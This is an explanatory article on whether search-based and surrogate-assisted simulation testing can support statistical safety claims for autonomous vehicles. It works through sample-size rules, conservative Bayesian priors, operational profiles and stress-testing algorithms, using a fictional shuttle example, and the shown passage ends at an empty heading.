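# Search-based and surrogate-assisted testing as safety evidence for learned autonomous systems

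## What these tests do and what a safety claim needs

Search-based testing looks for failures in a system by letting an optimisation algorithm choose the tests. The algorithm uses the results of earlier tests to pick the next one, so testing moves towards the situations the system handles worst. Developers of self-driving vehicles, driver-assistance functions and satellite systems use it in simulation. Because simulations take time, some developers add a surrogate model, a faster model that learns from earlier simulations to predict how the next one would end. Both tools are good at finding faults, but it is harder to establish whether their results can also support a claim that a vehicle is safe.

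On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules build on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs describe the drafts as relying more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Passing a fixed list of tests is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the manufacturer also has to argue what its tests prove.

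### Testing from outside, in simulation

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its inner model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A large neural network is too complex in this sense, since engineers can read every weight and still not know when the car it steers will brake. The alternative to black-box testing is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has some property whatever happens around it and works for small networks. Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for it, and Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) still called scaling a challenge in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*.

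The remaining option is to give the system an input and observe its output. Moss and colleagues did this with a network that detects runways for an aircraft on approach. Each test had two inputs, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. A simulator turned these into an image, and the result was 1 if the network missed the runway and 0 otherwise.

A test of a vehicle has to play out a whole encounter, because a requirement such as never hitting a pedestrian depends on what both the vehicle and the pedestrian do. Public roads are a poor place for such tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) ranks test sites by how much the tester controls, from public roads (least) to closed courses to simulators (most). Corso and colleagues write that real-world testing can be too dangerous during development, and *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous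 Driving Systems Testing* (2025) lists severe time, resource and legal limits on it.

Simulation removes the danger of testing, but there are still too many possible tests to run them all. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests how a driving system brakes for a pedestrian crossing ahead of it. Each test has three parameters: the vehicle's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's speed. In a detailed simulator, one test took about 30 seconds. Trying every combination of 100 values per parameter would take a million tests, or 347 days on one machine, and would still leave gaps because speeds and distances vary continuously. A fourth parameter with 100 values, such as light brightness, would raise the time to 95 years. Some systems take far longer to simulate. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin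 and colleagues, 2023) mentions a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes per run.

It would help if testers could run only the hard cases and assume the system passes the easier ones. This requires consistency, meaning that passing a critical test implies passing the less critical ones. Li and colleagues checked eight open autopilots for consistency and for a related property, reproducible behaviour, and most fell short. An autopilot that lacks consistency could stop for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead but drive on when the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead.

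### Scenarios and the probability of failure

A scenario is a described course of events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road in front of a vehicle. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, and an abstract scenario puts that description into machine-readable form. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range. Only a concrete scenario, which gives every parameter a single value, can be run as a test.

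An invented example gives these terms some numbers. A town wants to run a small automated shuttle. Its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions its makers designed it for, is a fixed route through the centre, in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 25 km/h. The logical scenario of interest is a pedestrian crossing in front of the shuttle, with three parameters:

- the shuttle's speed, from 5 to 25 km/h;
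- the distance ahead at which the pedestrian steps out, from 2 to 40 metres;
- the pedestrian's speed, from 0.5 to 3 metres per second.

The operator wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the shuttle will have at most one collision per 100,000 such encounters. This confidence level means that if the true collision rate were above the limit, the testing procedure would have at most a 5% chance of leading the operator to make the claim. The whole example is fictional, including the limit, which isn't taken from any regulation.

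The ODD fixes where and when the shuttle may drive. How often it will meet each kind of encounter there is the subject of the operational profile, the probability distribution of situations that a system will meet in use. On the shuttle's route most pedestrians might step out more than 20 metres ahead and walk at an ordinary pace, while a child running out at 5 metres would be possible but rare. Given a profile, failure probability has an exact meaning. It is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the profile, which Zhao and colleagues write as an integral. In slightly simpler notation:

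$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_{D} I(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $x$ is a concrete scenario, $D$ is the set of all concrete scenarios in the ODD, and $p(x)$ is the probability density that the profile gives to $x$. The failure indicator $I(x)$ equals 1 if the system fails in $x$ and 0 otherwise. The integral is therefore the total probability of the scenarios in which the system fails, and the operator claims that $P_{\text{fail}} \leq 10^{-5}$.

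Because of the weighting by $p(x)$, a small failure region can contribute more to the failure probability than a large one. Suppose the shuttle has two failure regions, meaning connected sets of parameter values for which it fails. In the first, people sprint out close ahead. This region fills 2% of the parameter space, but such encounters have a probability of one in a million on this route. In the second, the shuttle loses track of very slow walkers at middle distance. This region fills 0.01% of the space, but such encounters have a probability of 3 in 100,000 because the route passes a care home. Together the regions give a failure probability of $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$, three times the limit. Tests spread evenly over the parameter space would fall in the first region 200 times as often as in the second, but repairing the first failure would only lower the failure probability to $3 \times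 10^{-5}$.

Faults in real software are similarly uneven in how often they cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of these faults would leave the risk nearly unchanged.

Software engineering has long distinguished operational testing from directed testing. Operational testing draws cases at random from the operational profile, so situations appear in the tests about as often as they do in use. Directed testing, which includes search-based testing, picks cases because they are likely to reveal failures.

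### Search, surrogates and near misses

A search needs a range for each parameter, a fitness function and an oracle. The oracle is the rule for whether a test passes or fails. The fitness function scores how close each test came to failing. For the shuttle, the score could be the smallest gap between vehicle and pedestrian. The algorithm runs a few scenarios, keeps those that came closest to failing, alters them slightly and runs them again, repeating this over many rounds. If the smallest gap is 4 metres in one encounter and 0.6 metres in another, the next round tests variations of the second. Pass/fail results alone couldn't guide that choice, because both tests passed.

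Because these searches steer toward failures, the share of their tests that fail does not estimate how often the vehicle would fail in traffic. In the pedestrian test of Sorokin and colleagues, a search that used only the detailed simulator produced confirmed failures in 20% of its tests on average. A search with a surrogate model reached 55%, and their own method, which switches between a detailed and a simple simulator, reached 60%. All three methods tested the same driving software, so the percentages measure how well each method picks its tests.

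A surrogate model takes the parameters of a scenario and predicts the score or the verdict without running the simulation. Nejati and colleagues describe two uses: steering the search towards regions where failures seem likely, and replacing the simulation with the prediction. After a few hundred runs, a surrogate for the shuttle might predict a gap of 6 metres, give or take 1, for a new encounter. The tester would skip that simulation but would run one where the predicted gap was half a metre. The surrogate-assisted search in the *SimFusion* comparison worked this way, accepting a prediction only if its whole margin of error lay on one side of the line between pass and fail. The reliability of such predictions depends on the model and its training data, but the result of a skipped test is always a prediction of what the simulator would have shown.

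The word "surrogate" has another meaning in road safety, where a surrogate safety measure is an event or quantity that stands in for harm, such as a near miss in place of a crash. Such a measure changes what counts as a failure, whereas a surrogate model changes how the tester learns of one. Zhao and colleagues let "failure" mean a crash, a fatality, a near miss or a human taking over, depending on what the assessor cares about. The oracle of Sorokin and colleagues records a failure when the vehicle gets too close to the pedestrian while still moving, even if it hits no one.

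Li and colleagues warn that an observed violation is very different from a risk inferred from such measures. Still, the near-miss rate can serve as a cautious upper limit on the rate at which moving vehicles hit pedestrians in the same set of encounters, because every such collision also counts as coming too close. Claiming a collision rate well below the near-miss rate requires further evidence about how many near misses turn into crashes.

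A simulator, even a crude one, computes the encounter step by step with the driving software in the loop, while a surrogate model predicts the outcome directly from the scenario parameters. Simulators can also be wrong. The simple and detailed simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used for their pedestrian and lane-cutting tests gave the same verdict on 78.5% of scenarios. A near miss predicted by a surrogate model therefore might not correspond to a collision on the road, because the simulator might not reproduce it, the real street might not match the simulator, and a real near miss might leave the pedestrian unhurt.

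### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. In the notation above, they are:

- **Falsification:** find any $x$ with $I(x) = 1$.
- **Most-likely failure analysis:** among all $x$ with $I(x) = 1$, find the one with the largest $p(x)$.
- **Failure probability estimation:** compute $P_{\text{fail}}$, the expected value of $I(x)$ when $x$ comes from the operational profile.

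A plain search does falsification. It needs parameter ranges but no profile, and it suits claims about defects. One reproducible collision is enough to refute the claim that the shuttle never hits a pedestrian within its ODD, or to show that a new software version has a fault, provided the vehicle could have avoided the collision. Li and colleagues find that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so reject it for failing impossible tests. At 20 km/h, braking at 5 m/s², the shuttle needs 3.1 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, so no software could stop it in time for a pedestrian who steps out 2 metres ahead. That test reveals no defect, but the collision still belongs in the operator's collision rate, because the claim about that rate covers all collisions, including unavoidable ones.

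Finding the most likely failure requires a profile, or at least a ranking of encounters by probability. It helps a developer decide what to repair first, and it supports claims about which failure is most credible in service. It does not give a failure rate. Two shuttles could share the same most likely failure, while one fails only in a small region around it and the other in a broad region with a hundred times the probability. The most likely failure can also change with the choice of parameters. If the tester describes encounters by the seconds until the shuttle arrives instead of by its distance in metres, the density $p(x)$ may peak at a different failing encounter, although $P_{\text{fail}}$ stays the same.

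A claim that limits how often failures happen, such as the shuttle claim, requires estimating the failure probability. Corso and colleagues call this task important for acceptance and certification. It is also the most demanding of the three, since errors in the profile carry over directly into the estimate. Moss and colleagues point out that estimating the probability also achieves the other two goals, because it involves modelling where the failures lie and how likely each one is, and the most likely can then be read off. Even a long list of failures does not give the probability, because it doesn't include how likely each one is. The runway study by Moss and colleagues set out to estimate the probability for this reason, and in 2023 the method was helping to supplement the US aviation regulator's certification process for the learned components of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

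If the search finds no failures, none of the three tasks can show that the system never fails, which requires a formal proof. Corso and colleagues do allow a system to count as safe if no failure has appeared after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, but that conclusion depends on what counts as adequate.

Most research has pursued the first goal. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a car company which open questions in testing mattered most. One of the two top-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, was how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system, which learns the whole path from sensors to driving decisions. The researchers then screened 1,389 papers and kept 17 that were relevant to the top two questions. Only one dealt with completeness. The other 16 were mainly about generating critical scenarios, although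 one of those also estimated a failure probability.

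## Stating the claim and counting the tests it requires

Before testing starts, the shuttle operator has to define "collision" and "encounter", and settle how often each kind of encounter occurs, because anyone who could change these after seeing the results could change the verdict.

The operator defines the failure event as any contact between the shuttle and a pedestrian, at any speed and regardless of fault. The unit of exposure is harder to choose, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) list several options in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A rate per hour suits a system that controls a process continuously, while a probability of failure per demand suits an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else goes wrong. They suggest a rate per flight for flight-control software because it is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and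 landing.

The shuttle claim is a rate per crossing encounter. Converting its limit, one collision per 100,000 encounters, into everyday terms is a useful check on it. If one shuttle has 200 such encounters a day, the limit allows it a collision every 500 days, and a town with five shuttles could expect one every 100 days. The operator might well decide at this point that the limit is too lax. If it stays, the full claim is:

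> For software version 1.0, on the town route, in daylight and on dry roads, the probability that a crossing encounter drawn from the operational profile ends in contact with the pedestrian is at most 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the shuttle fails with probability $p$ in each encounter and the encounters are independent draws from the profile. It gets through one encounter with probability $1-p$ and through $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The operator wants a shuttle at or above the limit to have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting $p$ to the limit gives

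$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \geq \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(0.05)$ is close to $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. With $p = 10^{-5}$, the shuttle needs 299,572 encounters without a collision, or about 300,000.

If the plan allows for one collision, the 5% has to cover the chance of either no failure or exactly one:

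$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \leq 0.05$$

Allowing one collision raises the number of encounters required to about 474,000. The operator has to decide in advance whether to allow it. Someone who plans for 300,000 encounters without a collision, sees one, and then extends the test to 474,000 has given the shuttle two chances to pass. A shuttle whose collision rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The larger number also applies only if the developers don't change the software. If they repair the fault behind the collision, they have a new version, and on the strict reading its count starts again from zero.

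A shuttle that only just meets the limit will usually fail this test. At half the permitted collision rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a collision, and at a tenth of the permitted rate it has a 74% chance. The plan that allows one collision raises the 74% chance to 92% but requires 174,000 more encounters. The shuttle described earlier, with two failure regions and a failure probability of $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$, would pass the 300,000-encounter test about once in 11,000 attempts.

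The detailed simulator that Sorokin and colleagues used takes 30 seconds per test. At that speed, 300,000 encounters would take 104 days on one machine or about a day on a hundred machines. One shuttle on the street, with 200 encounters a day, would need just over four years.

Showing that a failure probability lies below a limit takes far fewer test runs than measuring it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that plain random sampling needs about $10^{r+2}$ runs to estimate a probability near $10^{-r}$ with an error of 10%. A shuttle exactly at its limit would need ten million runs, which would produce about a hundred collisions. Importance sampling, which draws more tests from the dangerous encounters and corrects for the oversampling afterwards, can reduce this number of runs.

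The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A simulator can draw each encounter afresh, but a quiet, sunny week on a real street produces hundreds of similar encounters in a row. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much confidence failure-free tests justify when an assessor has some doubt about independence. As these tests accumulated, the justified confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures can come from a lasting stretch of easy conditions as well as from a good system.

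### Very rare failures

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure rule to miles driven. Its benchmark is the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Fully autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years.

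That is the best case, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. These calculations assume that every mile is equally risky and independent of the others, and that the human death rate is known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

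The result applies mainly to deaths. For reported injuries, the failure-free distance was 3.9 million miles, or two months for the fleet, and for reported crashes it was 1.6 million miles. The time required also depends heavily on fleet size. A December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, 275 million miles would take a little over five months. But a fleet of that size would already be in public use, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release the vehicles, unless the maker released them in stages.

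Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. The expected time to its first failure is about ten billion hours, or about 114 years with ten thousand copies running in parallel.

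Butler and Finelli also asked whether reliability growth models could shorten the wait. These models fit a curve to the falling failure rate as developers find and remove faults, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, the curve reached the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take an expected 340,000 years of running. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the wait for a failure would drop to 16 days. The shuttle benefits less from this effect, because one machine can simulate 2,880 encounters a day while a shuttle on the street meets 200.

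Littlewood and Strigini explain why repairs bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They concluded that no method existed for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software, even when assessors combined test results with other evidence. By "ultra-high" they meant requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a requirement is not absurd, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

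Many later writers took this as a fixed limit, often at a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagree, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then concerns the test equipment and the oracle rather than the number of tests. For the shuttle claim, running 300,000 simulated encounters is feasible, but showing that they resemble real ones is harder.

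### Using evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule doesn't account for what the operator knew before testing. Suppose engineers have used conventional methods to verify the shuttle's simple emergency brake, which is separate from its learned driving software. It seems wasteful to test the shuttle as if nobody knew anything about it.

Bayesian inference is one way to use this knowledge. The assessor describes the unknown failure probability with a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each value before the test, and then updates it with the results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. An engineer may have grounds for being 90% sure that the failure probability is below one in a million, but not for saying how that 90% divides among the smaller values. When a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on these details of the prior.

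Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the idea for claims that rest on expert judgement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to autonomous vehicles, whose test records may include failures.

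1. The operator states a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, ten times better than the claim requires. Call this confidence $\theta$.
2. Infinitely many prior distributions agree with that belief. The method looks for the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test.
3. For a test without failures, the worst prior has just two points. It puts the 90% at exactly $\varepsilon$, the least impressive value that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the limit $p = 10^{-5}$, where a bad shuttle is hardest to tell from a good one.
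4. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with the belief, after $n$ clean encounters:

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

After 83,000 clean encounters, the weight on the good possibility has fallen from 0.9 to 0.828, and the weight on the bad one from 0.1 to 0.044. The good possibility now accounts for 95% of the remaining weight, so the operator can stop testing.

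The mileage column below shows Zhao and colleagues' results for the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. These results assume a prior belief that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the claim is only that they are as safe.

| Belief before the test | Shuttle: clean encounters | Cars: miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-failure rule) | 300,000 | 275 million |
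| 90% confident that the stricter goal is met | 83,000 | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the stricter goal is met | 571,000 | 476 million |

The 95% in the first row describes how rarely the procedure would pass a bad system, while in the other two rows it is the assessor's probability that the claim is true.

For the shuttle, the method reduces testing only if the prior confidence is above about 56% and the goal is much stricter than the claim. If the operator were 90% sure of a failure probability below $9 \times 10^{-6}$, barely better than the limit, the test would grow to about 747,000 encounters, because a shuttle at that level and one at the limit produce nearly the same record. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the stated belief gives no reason to expect anything better.

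A single collision sharply changes the number of encounters required. The method then also needs a floor, which is the lowest failure probability the vehicle could have. Suppose the floor is $10^{-7}$, because someone will occasionally step out too close for any vehicle to stop. After one collision, the shuttle with the 90% belief needs about 541,000 encounters in total, more than the 474,000 under the classical rule. The total is this high because the worst prior now puts the good possibility at the floor, where a collision would have been very unlikely.

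At 95% prior confidence the formula requires no testing, so the claim can depend entirely on the prior. The prior therefore has to be based on evidence that the assessor can inspect. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems that passed similar verification and proved free of safety faults after long use. Simple safety subsystems such as the emergency brake are the best candidates, because engineers can verify them more fully than a neural network. Failure-free simulation can also raise the prior, but the assessor can't then count the same runs as test results. Search-based testing could contribute in the same way, although in 2025 Zhao and colleagues still described converting such evidence into a numerical belief as an open problem.

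A worst-case prior is also worst only for a particular question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the first prior to estimate the expected failure rate produces optimistic results.

### Records that omit the type of failure

Using the worst prior protects the assessor against optimistic beliefs, but not against missing data. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that watches a vehicle's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. They compared an assessor who knows which type of failure occurred with one whose log records only that the monitor failed.

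With no failures on record, the two assessors need the same amount of testing. After one failure, the amounts can differ greatly. In one comparison, both assessors had seen about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions before the failure. With beliefs that set a minimum rate for each type of error, the assessor who knew the type needed about $10^{13}$ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, a thousand times as many as the assessor with the coarse log needed.

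With weaker beliefs, the better-informed assessor could never regain confidence. Suppose the assessor believes only that a good monitor makes some errors, with no minimum for each type. A good monitor might then miss dangers very rarely and never raise a false alarm. That monitor cannot have produced a log that contains a false alarm, so in the worst case the only possibility left is a bad monitor. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure never faces this problem, and so ends up too confident.

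When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and keeping the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. The shuttle operator can avoid this by recording, for every collision, whether the shuttle failed to detect the pedestrian, detected the pedestrian but misjudged the path, or braked too late.

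### Estimating the operational profile

Street traffic presents random encounters in the right proportions, but in a simulator the tester has to set those proportions. If they are wrong, even 300,000 random draws won't support a claim about the town where the system will operate.

To estimate the profile, the operator could drive the route for a few months with a safety driver on board and record the three parameters of every crossing. The simplest profile divides the parameter space into cells and gives each cell its share of the recorded encounters. If $w_i$ is the share of cell $i$ and $p_i$ is the shuttle's failure probability within that cell, then

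$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses a weighted sum of this kind for single learned components. It divides the ODD into situations, such as a windy night with rain, and counts successes and failures separately for each. It reports a large uncertainty for situations with few trials. For an object detector trained on driving images, the separate counts revealed situations where the detector performed poorly and gaps in the data, which a single overall failure rate had hidden.

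In the sum, an error in a cell's share is multiplied by the failure probability in that cell. Misjudging how many people cross 30 metres ahead at a normal pace hardly matters if the shuttle always stops for them, but an error in the share of a cell where it always fails carries over in full to $P_{\text{fail}}$. Such cells tend to be rare, because developers have usually dealt with the common situations, so the profile is least reliable for the cells where its errors affect the result most.

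The slow walkers from the care home, for example, make up 3 in 100,000 encounters. If the operator records 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none involves a slow walker. Their share in the profile is then zero, so the simulator never generates one, and the shuttle will probably pass its 300,000 tests even though its failure probability is three times the limit.

The zero-failure rule also applies to types of encounter that are missing from the recording. If a type never appears in 10,000 recorded encounters, its true share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is 30 times the collision rate that the claim permits. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 recorded encounters, as many as the road test that the simulator was supposed to replace. Someone who knows about the care home can put a camera outside it and count slow walkers directly, but this works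 only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

Fitting a smooth curve to the records fills the empty cells, but the result then depends on which curve is chosen. Suppose the recorded pedestrians average 1.4 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.25. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts about 5 pedestrians in a million above 2.5 metres per second. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a longer upper tail and puts about 390 in a million above that speed. Records of a few hundred ordinary walkers would give the operator little basis for choosing between the two distributions.

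### When roads, traffic or software change

A change in traffic alters the shares $w_i$, and a change in software alters the failure probabilities $p_i$. If the care home doubles in size and its residents' crossings double, the slow walkers' contribution rises from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $6 \times 10^{-5}$ without any change to the shuttle. An operator who has kept separate results for each cell can recalculate the total without new tests, as long as the new encounters fall within the range already tested. Electric scooters crossing at 6 metres per second would fall outside that range. Zhao and colleagues list new roads and roadworks among the reasons a profile drifts, and regard tracking it across a whole ODD as an unsolved problem.

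An operator who has only an overall pass record cannot use it to recalculate the system's reliability for a new environment. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody could predict its reliability in a new environment from tests in an old one.

Developers of learned systems update their software often, so a long record of improvement may be poor evidence about the latest version. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of records of how often human drivers took over from the software in Waymo's robotaxis. Zhao and colleagues extended that work in 2020 and judged such forecasts useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions.

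They also worked out how much an old version's record can count as evidence for a new version. The assessor states a confidence that the new version is no worse than the old, and the method again uses the worst prior consistent with that belief. Suppose shuttle version 1.0 has completed its 83,000 clean encounters and the developers release version 1.1. If the operator were certain that 1.1 is no worse, version 1.1 would need no further tests. At 99% confidence it would need about 24,000 clean encounters, and at 80% about 219,000.

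The last number is more than twice what version 1.0 needed, even though there is now more evidence. The 90% belief in the stricter goal was about version 1.0, and it supports version 1.1 only through the weaker belief that version 1.1 is no worse. If the engineers can verify the emergency brake again and justify the 90% for version 1.1 directly, 83,000 clean encounters are enough.

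## Running a search and reading the failures it finds

Before anyone runs 300,000 random encounters to test the shuttle claim, the developers will want to find and repair as many failures as they can. A search produces a list of scenarios in which the simulated shuttle failed, and somebody then has to work out which of the failures are defects.

### One search, round by round

The ranges of the shuttle's three parameters together form what *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) calls the search domain. Ranges alone can allow nonsensical tests. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) simulated a car sharing the road with a pedestrian, a leading car and a traffic sign. Domain experts set the ranges, and constraints made every run start from a sensible state,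 for instance with a safe gap to the leading car. The choice of parameters also limits what a search can find. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a standard test in which the car ahead brakes. The test varies only the speeds of the two cars and leaves out work zones, which make failures much more likely.

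The shuttle's developers might use two fitness functions. The smallest gap to the pedestrian measures how close a run came to a collision, and the shuttle's speed at that moment measures how bad the collision was or would have been. Combining them into one score would mean deciding how many kilometres per hour are worth a metre. NSGA-II, short for Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II, doesn't need that decision. Sorokin and colleagues used it for their pedestrian test, with 20 scenarios per round and three hours of computing. At 30 seconds per test, three hours allow about 360 tests, or 18 rounds. The search runs as follows:

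1. The algorithm spreads 20 starting scenarios over the search domain. Latin hypercube sampling does this by cutting each parameter's range into 20 slices and using every slice once.
2. The simulator runs the scenarios, and the fitness functions score them.
3. The algorithm ranks them. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on both scores and more dangerous on one. Scenarios that no other scenario dominates form the top rank, called the first front. Setting them aside and repeating the comparison gives the second front, and so on.
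4. To choose a parent, the algorithm draws a few scenarios at random and keeps the best-ranked one.
5. Crossover mixes the parameter values of two parents, and mutation then shifts some of the new values. Sorokin and colleagues gave each parameter a one-in-three chance of mutating, so on average one of the three changed.
6. The algorithm pools the old and new scenarios and keeps the best 20, front by front. If a front is too large to fit, it keeps the scenarios with the largest crowding distance, which *TESTNAV* (2026) describes as an estimate of how isolated a candidate's scores are. This stops the population from filling up with copies of one near miss.

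Steps 4 to 6 repeat, with a simulation of each new scenario, until time runs out. Four invented shuttle runs show how the ranking works:

| Run | Smallest gap | Speed at that moment | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m (contact) | 4 km/h | first |
| B | 0.6 m | 9 km/h | first |
| C | 1.5 m | 18 km/h | first |
| D | 2.0 m | 15 km/h | second |

Run C dominates run D because the shuttle passed closer and faster in C. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three can become parents, although only A was a collision. A variation of C might result in a collision at 18 km/h.

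The oracle determines which runs are listed as failures. The table contains one failure if the oracle requires contact, and two if it also counts any gap below one metre while the shuttle is moving, although the shuttle's behaviour is the same under both criteria.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) and diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) account for how often an encounter occurs, which NSGA-II does not. Testers usually apply them to disturbances that unfold over time, such as errors in the measured position of a pedestrian at each moment. Each test $x$ is then a whole sequence of errors, and its probability density $p(x)$ comes from a model of the sensor.

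AST uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the agent chooses the sensor error $a$ at each time step. A study of a truck, described below, used this reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} \log p(a) & \text{at each step before the end} \\ 0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision} \\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{if the run ends without one} \end{cases}$$

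Probabilities of successive errors multiply, so their logarithms add. The total reward for a run that ends in a collision is therefore the log-probability of its whole sequence of errors, and the agent maximizes its reward by finding the most likely sequence that causes a collision. The penalty for a run without a collision has a fixed part, $\alpha$, and a part that grows with $d_{\min}$, the closest distance between the vehicles.

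The distance term gives the agent a hint about which runs nearly failed. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an agent without this hint may learn to choose only likely errors and never reach a failure. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, they found failures without the hint with Go-Explore, an algorithm for problems in which rewards give little guidance. Other reinforcement learning methods did not find failures in the same scenarios.

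*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied AST to a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and found several categories of near mid-air collision. RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, accepted the system based on a certification case that included these results.

DiFS is designed to sample varied failures, with likely ones appearing more often. In the notation used earlier, it tries to draw from the density $I(x)\,p(x)/P_{\text{fail}}$, which is the profile restricted to failures. It starts by simulating random error sequences and keeping those that came closest to failing. It then trains a diffusion model on the sequences it kept. A diffusion model is a neural network, of the kind used in image generators, that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. The model generates new sequences, and the cycle repeats with a stricter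 threshold for keeping them, until only actual failures meet it.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) compared AST and DiFS on five simulated problems. On a lunar lander, 91% of AST's samples ended in failure, compared with 67% of DiFS's. But AST's samples mostly repeated one way of failing and resembled only 3% of a reference set of failures from random testing, while DiFS's samples resembled 88%.

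### A commercial truck

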